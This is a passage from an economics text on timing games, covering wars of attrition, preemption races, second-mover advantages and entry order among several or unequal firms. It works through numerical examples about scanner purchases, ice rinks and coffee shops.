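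But these dates have to coincide, because an ordinary owner has no reason to stay once it knows that its rival will never close. The difference between the dates has to be eliminated on the first day, so A closes then with probability 90 per cent, and any remaining contest ends by year 23. B's expected payoff is 9 and A's is 0. If the chance of never closing is one in ten thousand, A closes on the first day with probability 99 per cent.

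The rarer stubborn owners are, the more likely the weaker rink is to leave at once. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson reach a similar result in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* by giving each player a small chance of following a fixed irrational strategy. In their model, a more impatient player is weaker and may concede immediately.

The result depends on the two rinks having similar chances of never closing. If the chance is one in a hundred for A and one in ten thousand for B, neither closes on the first day. If B's chance is smaller still, B rather than A may close at once, despite its larger prize. An analyst who uses this argument has to estimate how likely each firm is to be stubborn, which is hard when both chances are tiny.

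Myatt combines private prizes with three small changes to the game: a player may be unable to leave, the winner may pay part of its own planned cost, or the contest may have a very distant time limit. Each change leaves a single equilibrium, and as the change becomes negligible, the player whom others expect to be weaker almost always leaves at once, even if that player's true prize is higher. Myatt concludes that these models cannot explain the long delays they were built to explain. But the effect is weaker when the change is not negligible, and nearly equal players will still fight.

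### Markets that fluctuate

In Example C, the rinks lose exactly 1 every year. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, instead let profits vary randomly with the state of the market and give one firm a higher exit value, the amount it gets for leaving. Each firm's plan depends only on the current state of the market. A firm's exit threshold is the market level below which it would leave if its rival never did. The firm with the higher exit value has the higher threshold, so it is the first to want to leave as conditions get worse.

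A firm will randomise only below its own threshold. The two firms must also randomise in the same market conditions, because a firm that is losing money leaves at once if there is no chance that its rival will go. These two requirements cannot both hold if the thresholds differ. Between the two thresholds, the firm with the better exit value leaves before any randomising begins, because its rival is not yet ready to leave.

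When the market declines steadily, the firms can avoid this problem because the market passes the lower threshold only once. The firm with the worse exit value can leave at that moment with some probability, say 20 per cent, which rewards its rival for having waited. When the market moves randomly, it crosses the threshold infinitely many times within any short period after first reaching it, so a 20 per cent chance of leaving at each crossing amounts to leaving for certain.

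Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that only equilibria without attrition remain, however small the randomness and the difference in exit values. The firm with the better exit value can leave in equilibrium, but if the difference is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which its rival leaves, so the argument does not always determine who leaves.

Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call this conclusion "unwarranted". A firm's chance of leaving can build up with the time the market spends at one particular level, so repeated crossings of that level do not make its exit certain. In their equilibrium, the firm with the lower exit value randomises in this way at its own threshold, and the other leaves for certain if conditions fall to a still lower level. Both firms hold out at a loss in the meantime, provided their exit values are not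 too far apart. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2024), in *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition*, give an example in which every equilibrium of this type involves randomising. Unequal firms with random profits can therefore still fight a war of attrition, but not with smooth exit rates.

### When the advantage shifts from one side to the other

In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, a bad year hurts both firms. Gieczewski studies contests in which a change that hurts one side helps the other, such as a shift in market share. Both players can see the current state, but neither knows how it will move. In the unique equilibrium, each player gives up when conditions have turned far enough against it, and both fight on in the disputed region between the two surrender points.

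Suppose that customers drift back and forth between the rinks, so that A loses 1 + θ a year and B loses 1 − θ, where θ starts at 0 and moves at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 after one year. Gieczewski's equations imply that each rink closes when its yearly loss reaches about 1.15. The contest lasts 2.4 years on average, and each rink's expected payoff is 2.6 instead of 0.

If A starts out losing 1.1 a year and B 0.9, A has an 18 per cent chance of surviving. In the classic mixed equilibrium, the same costs would give A a 55 per cent chance. If A instead starts out losing 1.2 a year, it closes at once. A larger prize or lower costs improve a player's chances by making it more willing to fight and its rival less so.

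Gieczewski also shows that as the state moves more and more slowly, the disputed region shrinks towards the point where the two players are equally strong. When their prizes are the same, the player with the lower costs therefore wins at once. Only an evenly matched pair still fights, and it wastes about half of the prize.

These results hold only if conditions do not tend to drift back towards the middle, so the model does not suit a market in which lost customers tend to return. They also require either that a player in a strong enough position would rather fight than leave, or that a player in a bad enough position must give up, for instance because it is bankrupt.

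The models also differ in what would end a contest early. If two firms hold out because neither knows the other's costs, publishing credible accounts could end the contest immediately. If they hold out because nobody can predict which way customers will move, publishing accounts would not help end it. The lengths of many similar contests offer another test. Under constant exit rates, contests are most likely to end near the start. In Gieczewski's model, very short contests are rare because it takes time for conditions to move far enough for either player to give up.

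## Solving games in which the follower does better or the advantage changes

The clinics in Example A race because leading beats following for years, and the ice rinks in Example C fight because following is always better. Many games fall between the two. A follower may copy a product for a fraction of what it cost to develop, or bring out a better one. The advantage may also shift from one role to the other over time. When returns are uncertain, a follower may also gain by learning from the leader's results.

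### The peak rule

*Innovation timing games* (Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, 2005) gives an algorithm for solving these games. When the firms are identical, the algorithm reduces to a rule about the peak of L, the date at which the leader's payoff is highest.

- If L is above F at the peak, fear of preemption brings the first move forward to T1, as in Example A.
- If F is above L at the peak, one firm moves at the peak, and the other follows in its own time and earns more.

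Smirnov and Wait (2018), in *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, put the rule in one line:

t* = the earliest date at which min[L(t), F(t)] is highest

A solver can trace whichever of L and F is lower at each date and find the highest point. This rule requires F to start at or above L and never rise as the leader's date gets later. If F did rise, a firm might delay moving in the hope of a better follower's payoff.

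In the second case, the leader gains nothing by moving earlier, when L is lower, or later, when L has begun to fall. The follower has no reason to preempt, because its payoff from leading would always be lower than what it expects from following. Either firm can be the leader, so there are two equilibria, and the firm that leads in one would prefer the other equilibrium.

When L has several peaks, it is safer to use the one-line version, in which the first move comes when the lower curve is highest. Suppose L climbs to 5 in year 4, while F is 6. L then dips and meets F in year 8, when both are 4, and later rises to 9. The lower curve is highest in year 4, so the first move comes then. L is above F at its highest peak, which suggests a race to year 8, but a firm that can get 5 by leading in year 4 will not wait until year 8 to get 4.

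Smirnov and Wait also show that, with identical firms, a change that raises L either brings the first move forward or leaves its date unchanged, and a change that raises F either delays the move or leaves its date unchanged.

### When the second scanner costs less

Example D is the same as Example A, except that the clinic that buys second pays only a fraction k of the scanner's price, perhaps because it can reuse the leader's plans and permits. If both buy at the same instant, both pay in full.

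The follower still buys when a year's delay would save it 4, which means when its own bill has fallen to 20. With a discount it reaches that point sooner, when the full price is 20/k. Before then the payoffs are:

L(t) = 100x − 6/k − 200x²

F(t) = 2/k

A smaller k raises F and lowers L, because the leader has less time alone. L still peaks in year 13.9, at a height of 12.5 − 6/k. L exceeds F there if 12.5 is more than 8/k, so the clinics race when k is above 0.64.

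| k | First purchase | Second purchase | Leader earns | Follower earns | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 9.2 | year 23.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | year 10.2 | year 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.64 | year 13.9 | year 18.6 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | year 13.9 | year 17.9 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5.83 |
| 0.5 | year 23.0 | year 23.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Between k = 1 and k = 0.64, a discount for the follower helps both clinics equally, because rent equalisation keeps their payoffs equal. The leader gains by buying later, at a lower price. At k = 0.64 the leader buys on the date it would choose if nobody threatened to buy first. Any further discount lowers the leader's payoff, because it shortens the leader's time alone and the leader is no longer under pressure to buy early.

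At k = 0.5, a clinic that bought in year 13.9 would have the only scanner for just over two years and would earn only 0.5. L now has a second, higher peak in year 23.0, the year in which buying together at the full price would earn each clinic the most. One clinic buys then, and the other follows at once and pays 10 instead of 20. The later peak becomes the higher one when k falls below 0.57, so a tiny fall in the follower's cost at that point delays the first scanner by nine years.

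The last two rows show equilibria in which the clinics somehow know who will lead. If neither will volunteer, they can randomise as the rinks did. At k = 0.6 each clinic starts to buy at a low rate after year 13.9, and L falls to 2 by year 16.1. L returns to 2 in year 23.0, so both clinics prefer to wait from year 16.1 until then. The chance that neither has bought by year 16.1 is 39 per cent, in which case the town has no scanner until at least year 23.0. Each clinic expects 2.5, so the pair expect 5.0 rather than 5.83.

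### How costly should imitation be?

Combined profit in Example D is highest at k = 0.64, where the clinics neither race nor hold out. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, reach the same conclusion for two firms entering a market whose demand grows randomly. The innovator pays a fixed cost I and the imitator a fixed cost K. In a race, each firm's value equals the follower's, which falls as K rises, while in a war of attrition it equals the leader's, which rises with K. Industry value therefore peaks at the K where the game switches between a war of attrition and a race.

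Their payoff formulas allow us to calculate that point. Let m be a lone firm's profit divided by each firm's profit when both are in the market. Let β be their measure of impatience, a number above 1 that falls when demand grows faster or becomes more uncertain. The regimes meet when K/I equals

[(1 + β(m − 1)) / m^β]^(1/(β − 1))

Example D has m = 2.5 and β = 2, so the formula gives 4/6.25 = 0.64. If a lone firm earned four times as much as a duopolist, the ratio would be 0.44, because the leader can tolerate cheaper imitation when its time alone is more valuable. With m still at 2.5, more uncertain demand that lowered β to 1.5 would raise the ratio to 0.68. More uncertainty therefore makes a war of attrition likelier, as Billette de Villemeur and colleagues found.

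A pharmaceutical company can be in a waiting contest in one line of business and a race in another. A rival can copy most drugs cheaply unless a patent prevents it, so without patents companies have a reason to wait. After India's Patents Act of 1970 made pharmaceutical products unpatentable, Indian firms freely copied drugs patented elsewhere. Vaccines are more likely to produce a race because they are much harder to copy. The finished product does not reveal the details of the production process, and a company that copies a vaccine must pay for its own clinical trials.

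The outcome that is best for the firms may not be best for their customers. In Example D, patients get the first scanner earliest when k = 1, but they wait longest for the second. With free copying, nobody buys until year 23.0. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find that free imitation is socially costly, and that the best imitation cost for society leads the firms to race unless customers gain a great deal from the imitator's arrival. Keeping the imitator out altogether can even be best for society.

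Firms can also change the cost themselves. An innovator may make its product harder to reverse-engineer, license it, or pay the rival to stay out for a while. Each option raises the value of leading, so a waiting contest can turn into a race without any change in the law. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* likewise measures the second-mover advantage by the ratio of the two entry costs.

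### Products that improve while firms wait

A follower can also do better by selling a better product. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can each launch one product. The quality available rises at a constant rate, and a product keeps the quality it had at launch. Once both firms are in the market, their profits depend only on the gap in quality.

The follower then waits the same length of time to open up the best gap, no matter when the leader moves. A later launch by the leader only postpones the follower's profits, so F falls at the discount rate and the peak rule applies. L rises relative to F over time because the leader's monopoly is worth more with a better product, so the curves cross at most once.

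If the payoff curves cross before L peaks, the firms race. If they cross at or after the peak, the firms reach what Dutta and colleagues call a maturation equilibrium. One firm launches at the peak of L and sells a modest product alone for a while, and the other develops the technology further and ends up earning more. Competition does not reduce the leader's monopoly profit. The firms' payoffs need not be equal because, although a firm that would earn less by following can always move before its rival, a firm that earns less by leading cannot make its rival go first.

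Whether the follower can profit by opening a gap in quality depends on the customers. In Dutta and colleagues' example, two firms compete on price for customers who differ in how much they will pay for quality. When these differences are large, the firms serve different customers and both earn more.

In both of the following cases, the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the least keen customers value quality half as much as the keenest, the firms race. The first product appears in year 5.8, although a leader safe from preemption would wait until year 10. If the least keen customers place no value on quality, the equilibrium is of the maturation type. The leader launches in year 7.4 and the follower ten years later, and the follower earns 3.5 per cent more than the leader.

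So the second-mover advantage in this example is slight even at its largest. The formulas imply that maturation occurs only if the keenest customers value quality about thirty times as much as the least keen. In the example, every customer also buys one of the two products, whatever the price. With that spread, the least keen would be paying about twelve times what the early product is worth to them, when in reality they would buy nothing. The example shows that maturation is possible, but it is weak evidence that it is common.

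Development costs give a stronger reason to expect the follower to do better. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001) extend the model of Dutta and colleagues in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*. They find a race with equal payoffs when improving quality costs little, but a waiting game when it costs a lot. The follower's advantage grows steadily with the cost of research. For innovations that cut production costs, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube find a waiting game at any level of research cost.

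These results all assume that firms react to each other. *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games* (Sun, 2025) compares that case with those in which both firms, or only one, can fix their launch dates in advance.

### Curves with several peaks

The formula for t* can fail when F rises. In Example B it gives joint adoption in year 36.9 and omits the race that begins in year 12.9. In other games it gives a date that is not an equilibrium.

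Smirnov and Wait's market with loyal customers is one such game. Each firm keeps the production costs it had when it entered. Once the rival enters, the leader's market share is a half if it spent no time alone in the market, and larger the longer it was alone. Suppose costs fall at 10 per cent a year from a level at which entry earns nothing, the interest rate is also 10 per cent, and the market lasts for ever. L then peaks at 1.27 in year 3.9 and again at 1.25 in year 6.9, while F rises throughout that time.

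The lower of the two curves peaks in year 6.9. But a firm that expected both to enter then would do better to lead in year 3.9, and each firm's fear that the other will do this starts a race. In the only equilibrium, the first entry comes in year 2.0 and each firm earns 1.03. Customer loyalty leaves both firms worse off. If they always split the market equally, the first entry would come in year 2.9 and each would earn 1.25.

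For identical firms with continuous curves, Smirnov and Wait give a procedure that works even if F rises. The solver marks every date at which F is at least as high as L and L is higher than at any earlier date.

1. If L equals F at a marked date, that date is a candidate, as in Example B.
2. In each stretch of time in which F stays at or above L, the last marked date is a candidate. If F is higher than L there, the follower does better.
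3. If L exceeds F at date 0, both firms may try to move at once.

These candidates cover every equilibrium in which firms do not randomise, and there can be several such equilibria. Smirnov and Wait describe two owners of similar assets whose price is rising, where the first sale lowers the price the second owner can get. The payoff curves cross three times, each time with L at a new high, and each crossing is an equilibrium. Both owners do best at the third. Under the formula for t*, they would wait until the end of the game, but by then each would be trying to sell first.

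Equilibria cannot always be ranked this way. If both firms earn the same payoff within each equilibrium, they agree on which is best, but if one equilibrium favours the follower, the firm that would have to lead in it may prefer another.

Payoff curves can also jump, for example when a city pays a bonus to the first clinic to install a scanner, but only until the end of year 12. If L is still rising at that point, the leader wants to buy as late as possible before the deadline. Continuous time has no last moment before the deadline, so no exact equilibrium exists. Smirnov and Wait restore an equilibrium by assuming a shortest possible interval between a purchase and the deadline.

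### Moving first to avoid a worse second place

Identical firms never race to move first if following pays more than leading at every date. Whenever the leader's payoff reaches a new high, the follower's payoff is higher still, so the follower could not have done better by leading earlier. Unequal firms can race even then, according to *Preemption with a Second-Mover Advantage* (Smirnov and Wait, 2020).

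The table shows how this can happen with two firms, A and B, for which leading is worthwhile only in year 4 or year 10.

| | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| A leads in year 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B leads in year 4 | 8 | 2 |
| A leads in year 10 | 3 | 12 |
| B leads in year 10 | 5 | 9 |

In both years each firm would rather follow than lead. But A knows that B won't lead in year 4, because B can get at least 9 by waiting. If A waits too, it will get 5 at best, so it leads in year 4 and gets 6. B gets 7, and together they earn 13 when they could have earned 14 or 15. A moves early because following will be worth less to it later, not because it wants to be first.

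With more dates, the same reasoning can repeat. B might move earlier still to avoid what A is about to do, and so on back to the start. Smirnov and Wait find that immediate entry is possible in a continuous version of the centipede game. In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing, and reasoning backwards leads the first player to take the larger share immediately.

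The iterative method that Smirnov and Wait published for such games in 2021 can miss equilibria and accept outcomes that are not equilibria, because it does not fully test what firms would do after every history. Steg (2022) shows this with simple examples in *On identifying subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes for timing games*. It is safer to write down both firms' plans for every later date, as in the table, and check each one. Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2026), in *General timing games with multiple players*, have since characterised the two-player case again under the condition that F never rises. They find a new type of preemption equilibrium and games with no equilibrium in pure strategies.

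### When the advantage changes hands

A game can begin as a waiting contest that may later become a race. In *Quick or Persistent?*, Steg and Thijssen (2015) imagine two coffee shops in one town that run the same kind of franchise and compete their profits away. Either can refit and switch to another franchise, which gives each shop a market to itself.

Suppose refitting costs 50 and the new business earns 10 a year for ever, while a lone shop in the old business would earn 20 a year now but 10 per cent less each year. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Switching now is worth 100 − 50 = 50, and staying behind is worth 20/0.2 = 100. Discounted to date 0, the payoffs are:

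L(t) = 50x

F(t) = 100x²

Following is better until year 6.9, when x is one half. After that, both shops want to be the one that leaves. L falls from the start, so the first 6.9 years are a war of attrition.

By the indifference formula, each shop switches at a rate of 0.1 / (2x − 1). The rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows without limit as year 6.9 approaches, because the prize for holding out shrinks to zero while the cost of delay does not. The probability that a given shop is still holding out at date t is 2 − 1/x. Half of these contests end within 2.6 years, and all of them end before the race can begin.

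An observer would never see the race, but ignoring it would give the wrong solution to the contest. If following stayed worth 50 more than leading in date-0 terms, the shops would switch at a rate of 0.1x, which falls over time, and the contest could go on indefinitely.

Steg and Thijssen show that an early end is certain only if payoffs change smoothly and predictably. When the two shops' profits fluctuate at random, the market can reach the race region before either shop has switched, however fast the switching rate climbs. Both shops know that they will then get only the follower's payoff. A shop close to the race region may therefore accept a lower payoff from leading now than it would if its rival could not preempt it.

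### Choosing what to do as well as when

In all these games the move is fixed and players choose only when to make it. A firm that announces a price, however, chooses both the price and the date. *On the timing of moves in two-player games* (Karp, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) develops a general two-player framework for this problem in continuous time. When players choose their actions as well as their timing, L depends on the action the leader picks, knowing that the follower will see it and respond.

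In *Timing Games*, a report on the wider project, Kováč and Schmidt find that the stronger firm often leads, but the order may reverse if one firm has a chance to deter the other's entry. They also closely link the continuous-time results to discrete-time games, and the race to T1 depended on that link.

A second-mover advantage can arise even when neither the costs nor the quality of the move change over time. In the model of *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra, 2025), two candidates of unequal appeal choose policy platforms. If they had to announce together, each would randomise to keep the other guessing, so each would rather wait and see the other's platform. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the stronger candidate announces first, with a platform pulled towards the existing policy.

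### Waiting that pays until a stock runs down

In a war of attrition, a player loses money by waiting and gains when the rival moves. Stańczak and Struski study a "reverse war of attrition", in which two shops earn money by waiting, and when one raises its price, the other pays a penalty for being last.

The shops must randomise their dates, because no pair of fixed dates is stable. The shop due to move first would gain by moving slightly later, as long as it stayed first. If both chose the same date, each would have a 50% chance of the penalty and would gain by moving slightly earlier.

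Suppose each shop earns 1 a week while both prices are low, 2 a week if only its own is low, and nothing extra once it has raised its price. The penalty for being last is 4, and the stock allows dates up to week 10. Let G(t) be the chance that a shop has moved by week t. Waiting another week brings in 1 if the rival has not moved and 2 if it has, so 1 + G on average. It also risks the penalty at the rate at which the rival is moving. A shop is indifferent when

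1 + G(t) = 4 × G′(t)

Solving this with G = 1 in week 10 gives G(t) = exp((t − t₀)/4) − 1, where t₀ is about 7.2. Neither shop moves before t₀, and each picks a random date between then and week 10, more likely late than early. Each shop's expected payoff is about 7.2. If both waited until week 10, each would expect 8, but either could then get almost 10 by moving just before.

A heavier penalty spreads the dates out. With a penalty of 8 instead of 4, the shops would start moving in week 4.5. Stańczak and Struski let the penalty grow as the stock shrinks, so the shops raise it by trading. They apply the same idea to two firms that put off maintenance, where the one that keeps running takes its rival's customers and wears out its machines faster.

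The result depends on two assumptions. First, the penalty must apply as soon as the rival moves, so that a shop cannot escape it by raising its own price an instant later. Second, changing a planned date must be expensive. Once the rival has moved, the remaining shop has already incurred the penalty and earns 2 a week, so it would like to stay longer than planned. Stańczak and Struski show that the equilibrium survives if a change of plan costs enough, but that it need not be subgame-perfect if changes are free.

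## Adjusting the prediction for more firms or unequal firms

In the two-clinic race of Example A, the second buyer has no rival left, so the leader knows how long it will be alone. With three firms, two rivals remain after the first move. Their contest can have more than one equilibrium, and the leader's payoff jumps depending on which one they play.

### How three firms can earn unequal rents

Example E has three identical firms, with the price and discount rate of Example A. Their yearly incomes depend on how many have adopted.

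| Number of adopters | Each adopter earns | Each other firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | – |

After the first adoption, the other two firms face the same choice as the firms in Example B. They can race, in which case one adopts in year 12.9 (or immediately if that year has passed), or they can wait and adopt together in year 36.9.

Suppose everyone expects firm A to adopt in year 17.4, and B and C to respond by waiting until year 36.9. A then earns 54.1, while B and C earn 46.6 each. In a two-firm race, B would adopt just before A. With three firms, A and C may respond to that move by racing instead of waiting. One of them then adopts at once, ending B's time as the only adopter, and B earns at most 44.8. B therefore lets A lead, even though B earns 7.5 less than A. The threat to race is credible because racing and waiting are both equilibria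 for the two remaining firms.

The firms earn unequal payoffs because they expect the response to the first adoption to depend on which firm makes it. If they expected the other two to wait regardless of who adopted first, undercutting would bring the first adoption forward to year 8.6, and all three would earn 41.6.

Fudenberg and Tirole's equal-rents result therefore does not extend to oligopolies in general. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler restore it by assuming, as in their two-firm proof, that a firm that has not invested earns the same however many rivals have invested. Each later race then has only one outcome, and a follower's payoff does not depend on when earlier firms moved. As a result, any number of identical firms all earn the same as the last investor. The clinics meet this condition, but the printing firms, which lose customers to a rival's press, do not.

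### Three clinics, solved backwards

With a third clinic in Example A, a clinic with a scanner earns 10 a year if no other clinic has one, 4 if two clinics have scanners and 2 if all three do.

1. The last clinic has no rival left, so it buys when 20 per cent of the price equals 2. The price is then 10, in year 30.0. Its payoff is 0.5, and the other clinics will earn the same.

2. Before that, two clinics race to be second. The second buyer earns 4 a year until year 30.0. By the rule for a two-firm race, the second and third prices must add up to 4/0.1 = 40, so the second clinic pays 30, in year 19.0.

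3. All three race to be first. The leader earns 10 a year until year 19.0, so the first and second prices must add up to 10/0.1 = 100. The leader pays 70, in year 10.5.

With only two clinics, the first purchase came in year 9.2. Adding a third clinic delays it, because competition to buy second brings the second purchase forward by four years and leaves the leader less time as the only owner.

### When two firms invest together

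If two clinics with scanners earn 7 a year each instead of 4, clinics compete harder to be second. The second and third prices must now add up to 70, so the second clinic pays 60, in year 12.0. Applying the rule again would give a first price of 40, which would put the first purchase after the second.

Instead, two clinics buy together in year 12.0. No clinic buys earlier to have time alone, because before then a year's delay saves at least 12 and a lone clinic earns only 10. The first purchase can't come later either. From year 12.0 on, being one of the first two buyers pays more than being last, so a clinic that saw a risk of ending up last would buy just before the others.

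| Income with two scanners | First purchase | Second purchase | Third purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | year 10.5, price 70 | year 19.0, price 30 | year 30.0, price 10 |
| 5 | year 12.0, price 60 | year 16.1, price 40 | year 30.0, price 10 |
| 6 | year 13.9, price 50 | year 13.9, price 50 | year 30.0, price 10 |
| 7 | year 12.0, price 60 | year 12.0, price 60 | year 30.0, price 10 |

Every clinic earns 0.5 in every row. As the income for two clinics rises, the first purchase comes later, until the first two purchases happen at the same time. Raising the income further makes the first purchase earlier.

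Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler give a procedure for any number of firms. It starts with the last investment, which comes at the date a firm with no rivals left would choose, and works back through the order one place at a time. At each place, the solver finds the date a firm would choose if it could earn that place's income for ever with no threat of preemption. If the next investment comes no later than that date, the two investments happen together. If the next investment comes later, the solver finds the earlier date that equalises the two firms' payoffs.

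Small differences in profit can therefore greatly change which firms invest at the same time. In their example with five firms, each investor earns 340 if it is the only one, 320 if there are two, 280 if there are four and 270 if there are five. If each of three investors earns 300, all five firms invest on different dates. If each earns 308, the second and third firms invest together, and if each earns 316, the first three do.

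These joint investments are deliberate, unlike the collisions that can happen when a race starts late. They also differ from the late joint adoption in Example B, because here the firms are racing and cannot agree to wait. The last firm joins a cluster only if there are more firms than the market can support.

Preemption alone can make firms buy at about the same time, so bunched purchases are easy to misread. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite studies of cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery shops, in which one firm's adoption sped up adoption by others. The researchers inferred that firms or customers were learning from each other. If the clinics were racing, we can still work out their profits from the purchase dates, as we did with two clinics. Two purchases at 60 and a third at 10 imply an income of 2 with three scanners and 7 with two. A lone clinic's income must be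 between 7 and 12, because at more than 12 a clinic would have bought earlier to be alone. Such bounds are looser with yearly data, in which purchases months apart look simultaneous.

### Why more rivals need not mean an earlier start

Suppose a fourth clinic could also buy a scanner, but a fourth scanner in the town would leave every clinic with no income from scans. One clinic will then never buy and will earn nothing, so the race to buy reduces the other three clinics' payoffs to zero as well. The third clinic pays 20, the full value of an income of 2 a year. At that price, delaying by a year saves 4, which is what a clinic earns in a year when there are two scanners. The second clinic therefore gains nothing by buying sooner, and it buys at the same time as the third.

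| Clinics that could buy | First purchase | Prices paid | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 13.9 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 2 | year 9.2 | 80, 20 | 2.0 |
| 3 | year 10.5 | 70, 30, 10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | year 9.2 | 80, 20, 20 | 0 |

The first rival brings the first purchase forward by almost five years. The second delays it, and the third cancels that delay. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) shows that when firms compete on quantity, having more than two firms never brings the first entry forward, and every entry after the first comes earlier than is best for society. A regulator who wants the first scanner sooner would therefore gain from a second potential buyer, but perhaps not from a third.

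### Two firms with different costs

Suppose there are again two clinics, with the same incomes as in Example A, but B must strengthen its floor to hold a scanner, so its total bill is always 25 per cent above the price A pays.

As a follower, B buys in year 25.3, when 20 per cent of its bill equals 4, and earns 1.6. If B leads, A follows in year 23.0, and B's payoff is 100x − 6 − 250x². B is indifferent between leading and following in year 12.1. A, whose costs are lower, is indifferent in year 8.7.

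Between those dates A would rather lead than follow, but B would not, so A can wait without risk while the price falls. A would prefer to wait until year 13.9, but from year 12.1 B would buy if A did not, so A buys just before year 12.1. It earns 7.2, compared with 2 as a follower.

| B's extra cost | A buys | A pays | B buys | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 9.2 | 80 | year 23.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
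| 10 per cent | year 10.4 | 71 | year 24.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 25 per cent | year 12.1 | 60 | year 25.3 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 per cent | year 13.9 | 50 | year 27.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 |

Rents become unequal gradually as the firms become less alike. A cost gap of 1 per cent raises A's payoff from 2.0 to only about 2.35, but a gap of 10 per cent more than doubles it. Once the gap passes about 41 per cent, B does not want to lead until after year 13.9, so A can buy on its preferred date.

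Smirnov and Wait prove the general version for firms whose leader payoffs rise steadily to a single peak. The stronger firm enters at the weaker firm's preemption date, when the weaker firm becomes indifferent between leading and following, or at the peak of its own leader payoff if that comes first. A solver therefore needs the leader and follower payoff curves for each firm. The effect of inequality is more intuitive here than in the randomised war of attrition, where the player with more to win was more likely to leave.

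### How a weaker firm can end up leading

Riordan proved in 1992 that when two unequal firms compete, the more efficient one moves first. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2012), in *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games*, show that a third firm can reverse the order. In the following example of their mechanism, clinic A is more efficient than two identical rivals, the B clinics, and the scanner's price is the same for all three.

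| Yearly income | Clinic A | Each B clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 11 | 10 |
| Two clinics | 5 | 4 against A, 4.5 against the other B |
| Three clinics | 3 | 1 |

If A buys first, the B clinics race for second place. Being third is worth so little that one of them buys in year 17.4, when the price is 35. If a B clinic buys first, the other B clinic would lose by preempting A, so A waits and buys second on its own best date, year 20.8, when the price is 25.

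If a B clinic leads, it therefore has over three more years alone than A would have. The extra time outweighs its lower income, so the two B clinics race to be first. One buys in year 9.3 at a price of 79, A buys in year 20.8, and the other B clinic buys in year 36.9. A earns 2.6, compared with the 1.3 it would earn by leading in year 9.3. The B clinics earn 0.1 each, so rents are equal only between those two.

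A less efficient firm can enter before a more efficient one even when the two are nearly alike. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's example of firms competing on quantity, this happens when the weaker firms' unit costs are only 4 per cent higher. Researchers who estimate models of market entry often assume that the most profitable firms enter first, because the models otherwise have several equilibria. If the firms were racing to enter, that assumption may lead researchers to overestimate the early entrants' efficiency.

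The weaker firm can also lead in a duopoly if the stronger one expects a much better opportunity later. The table gives an example in which the first entry can come only in year 3, 6 or 12.

| First entry | A earns if it leads | B earns if it leads | Either earns if it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 5.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Year 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Year 12 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

If neither firm entered before year 12, A would lead then and B would get 4. B would do better by leading in year 6, which would earn it 4.5. A would let it, because in that year A would get 5 by following and only 2 by leading. But A can earn 5.5 by leading in year 3, so it enters then instead of waiting until year 12.

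Smirnov and Wait call this a blocking entry equilibrium. A enters early to block B, which it expects would otherwise preempt it. They derive payoffs of this shape from a market in which firms choose between two technologies that improve at different rates. The leader may then enter too early and with the worse technology, as a phone maker might launch an unfinished handset to beat a rival. This equilibrium requires unequal firms and a leader's payoff with more than one peak.

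When firms differ, a subsidy for innovators can delay the first entry. A higher payoff for the leader never does this when firms are identical. In the table's example, suppose a subsidy raises B's payoff from leading in year 12 from 3 to 6. Both firms would now try to lead that year. If a coin toss decides which succeeds, B's expected payoff is 5 and A's is 8. B no longer wants to enter in year 6, so A no longer needs to enter in year 3 to block it, and the first entry moves from year 3 to year 12.

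Some unequal duopolies have no equilibrium in pure strategies. This can happen when the weaker firm wants to lead before the stronger firm's late opportunity, but by the weaker firm's best date the stronger firm would rather lead than follow. Each firm's best date then depends on a plan the other would not carry out.

### Rushes in large groups

In a very large market, no single firm's move changes another's prospects much, so no firm gains by preempting a particular rival. Firms may still care how many have moved before them. Park and Smith analyse games in which each player's reward depends on its place in the order and players cannot see each other move.

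Suppose a radio station gives a prize worth 10 to its second caller. Three people are listening, and each minute of waiting costs a listener 1. If each of the other two has already called with probability G, a call now wins with probability 2G(1 − G). At first each listener does better to let somebody else call, as in a war of attrition. The listeners can call gradually, at a rate that makes the expected prize, 20G(1 − G), rise by 1 a minute to match the cost of waiting.

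The expected prize peaks after 5 minutes, when G is one half, but the gradual phase ends before then. If the rush came at 5 minutes, each listener in it would have an expected prize of only 3.3, so everyone would prefer to call just before it, for an expected prize of almost 5. The rush therefore comes after 3.75 minutes, when G is one quarter. Calls just before the rush and during it are then both worth 3.75, and everyone who has not yet called does so at once.

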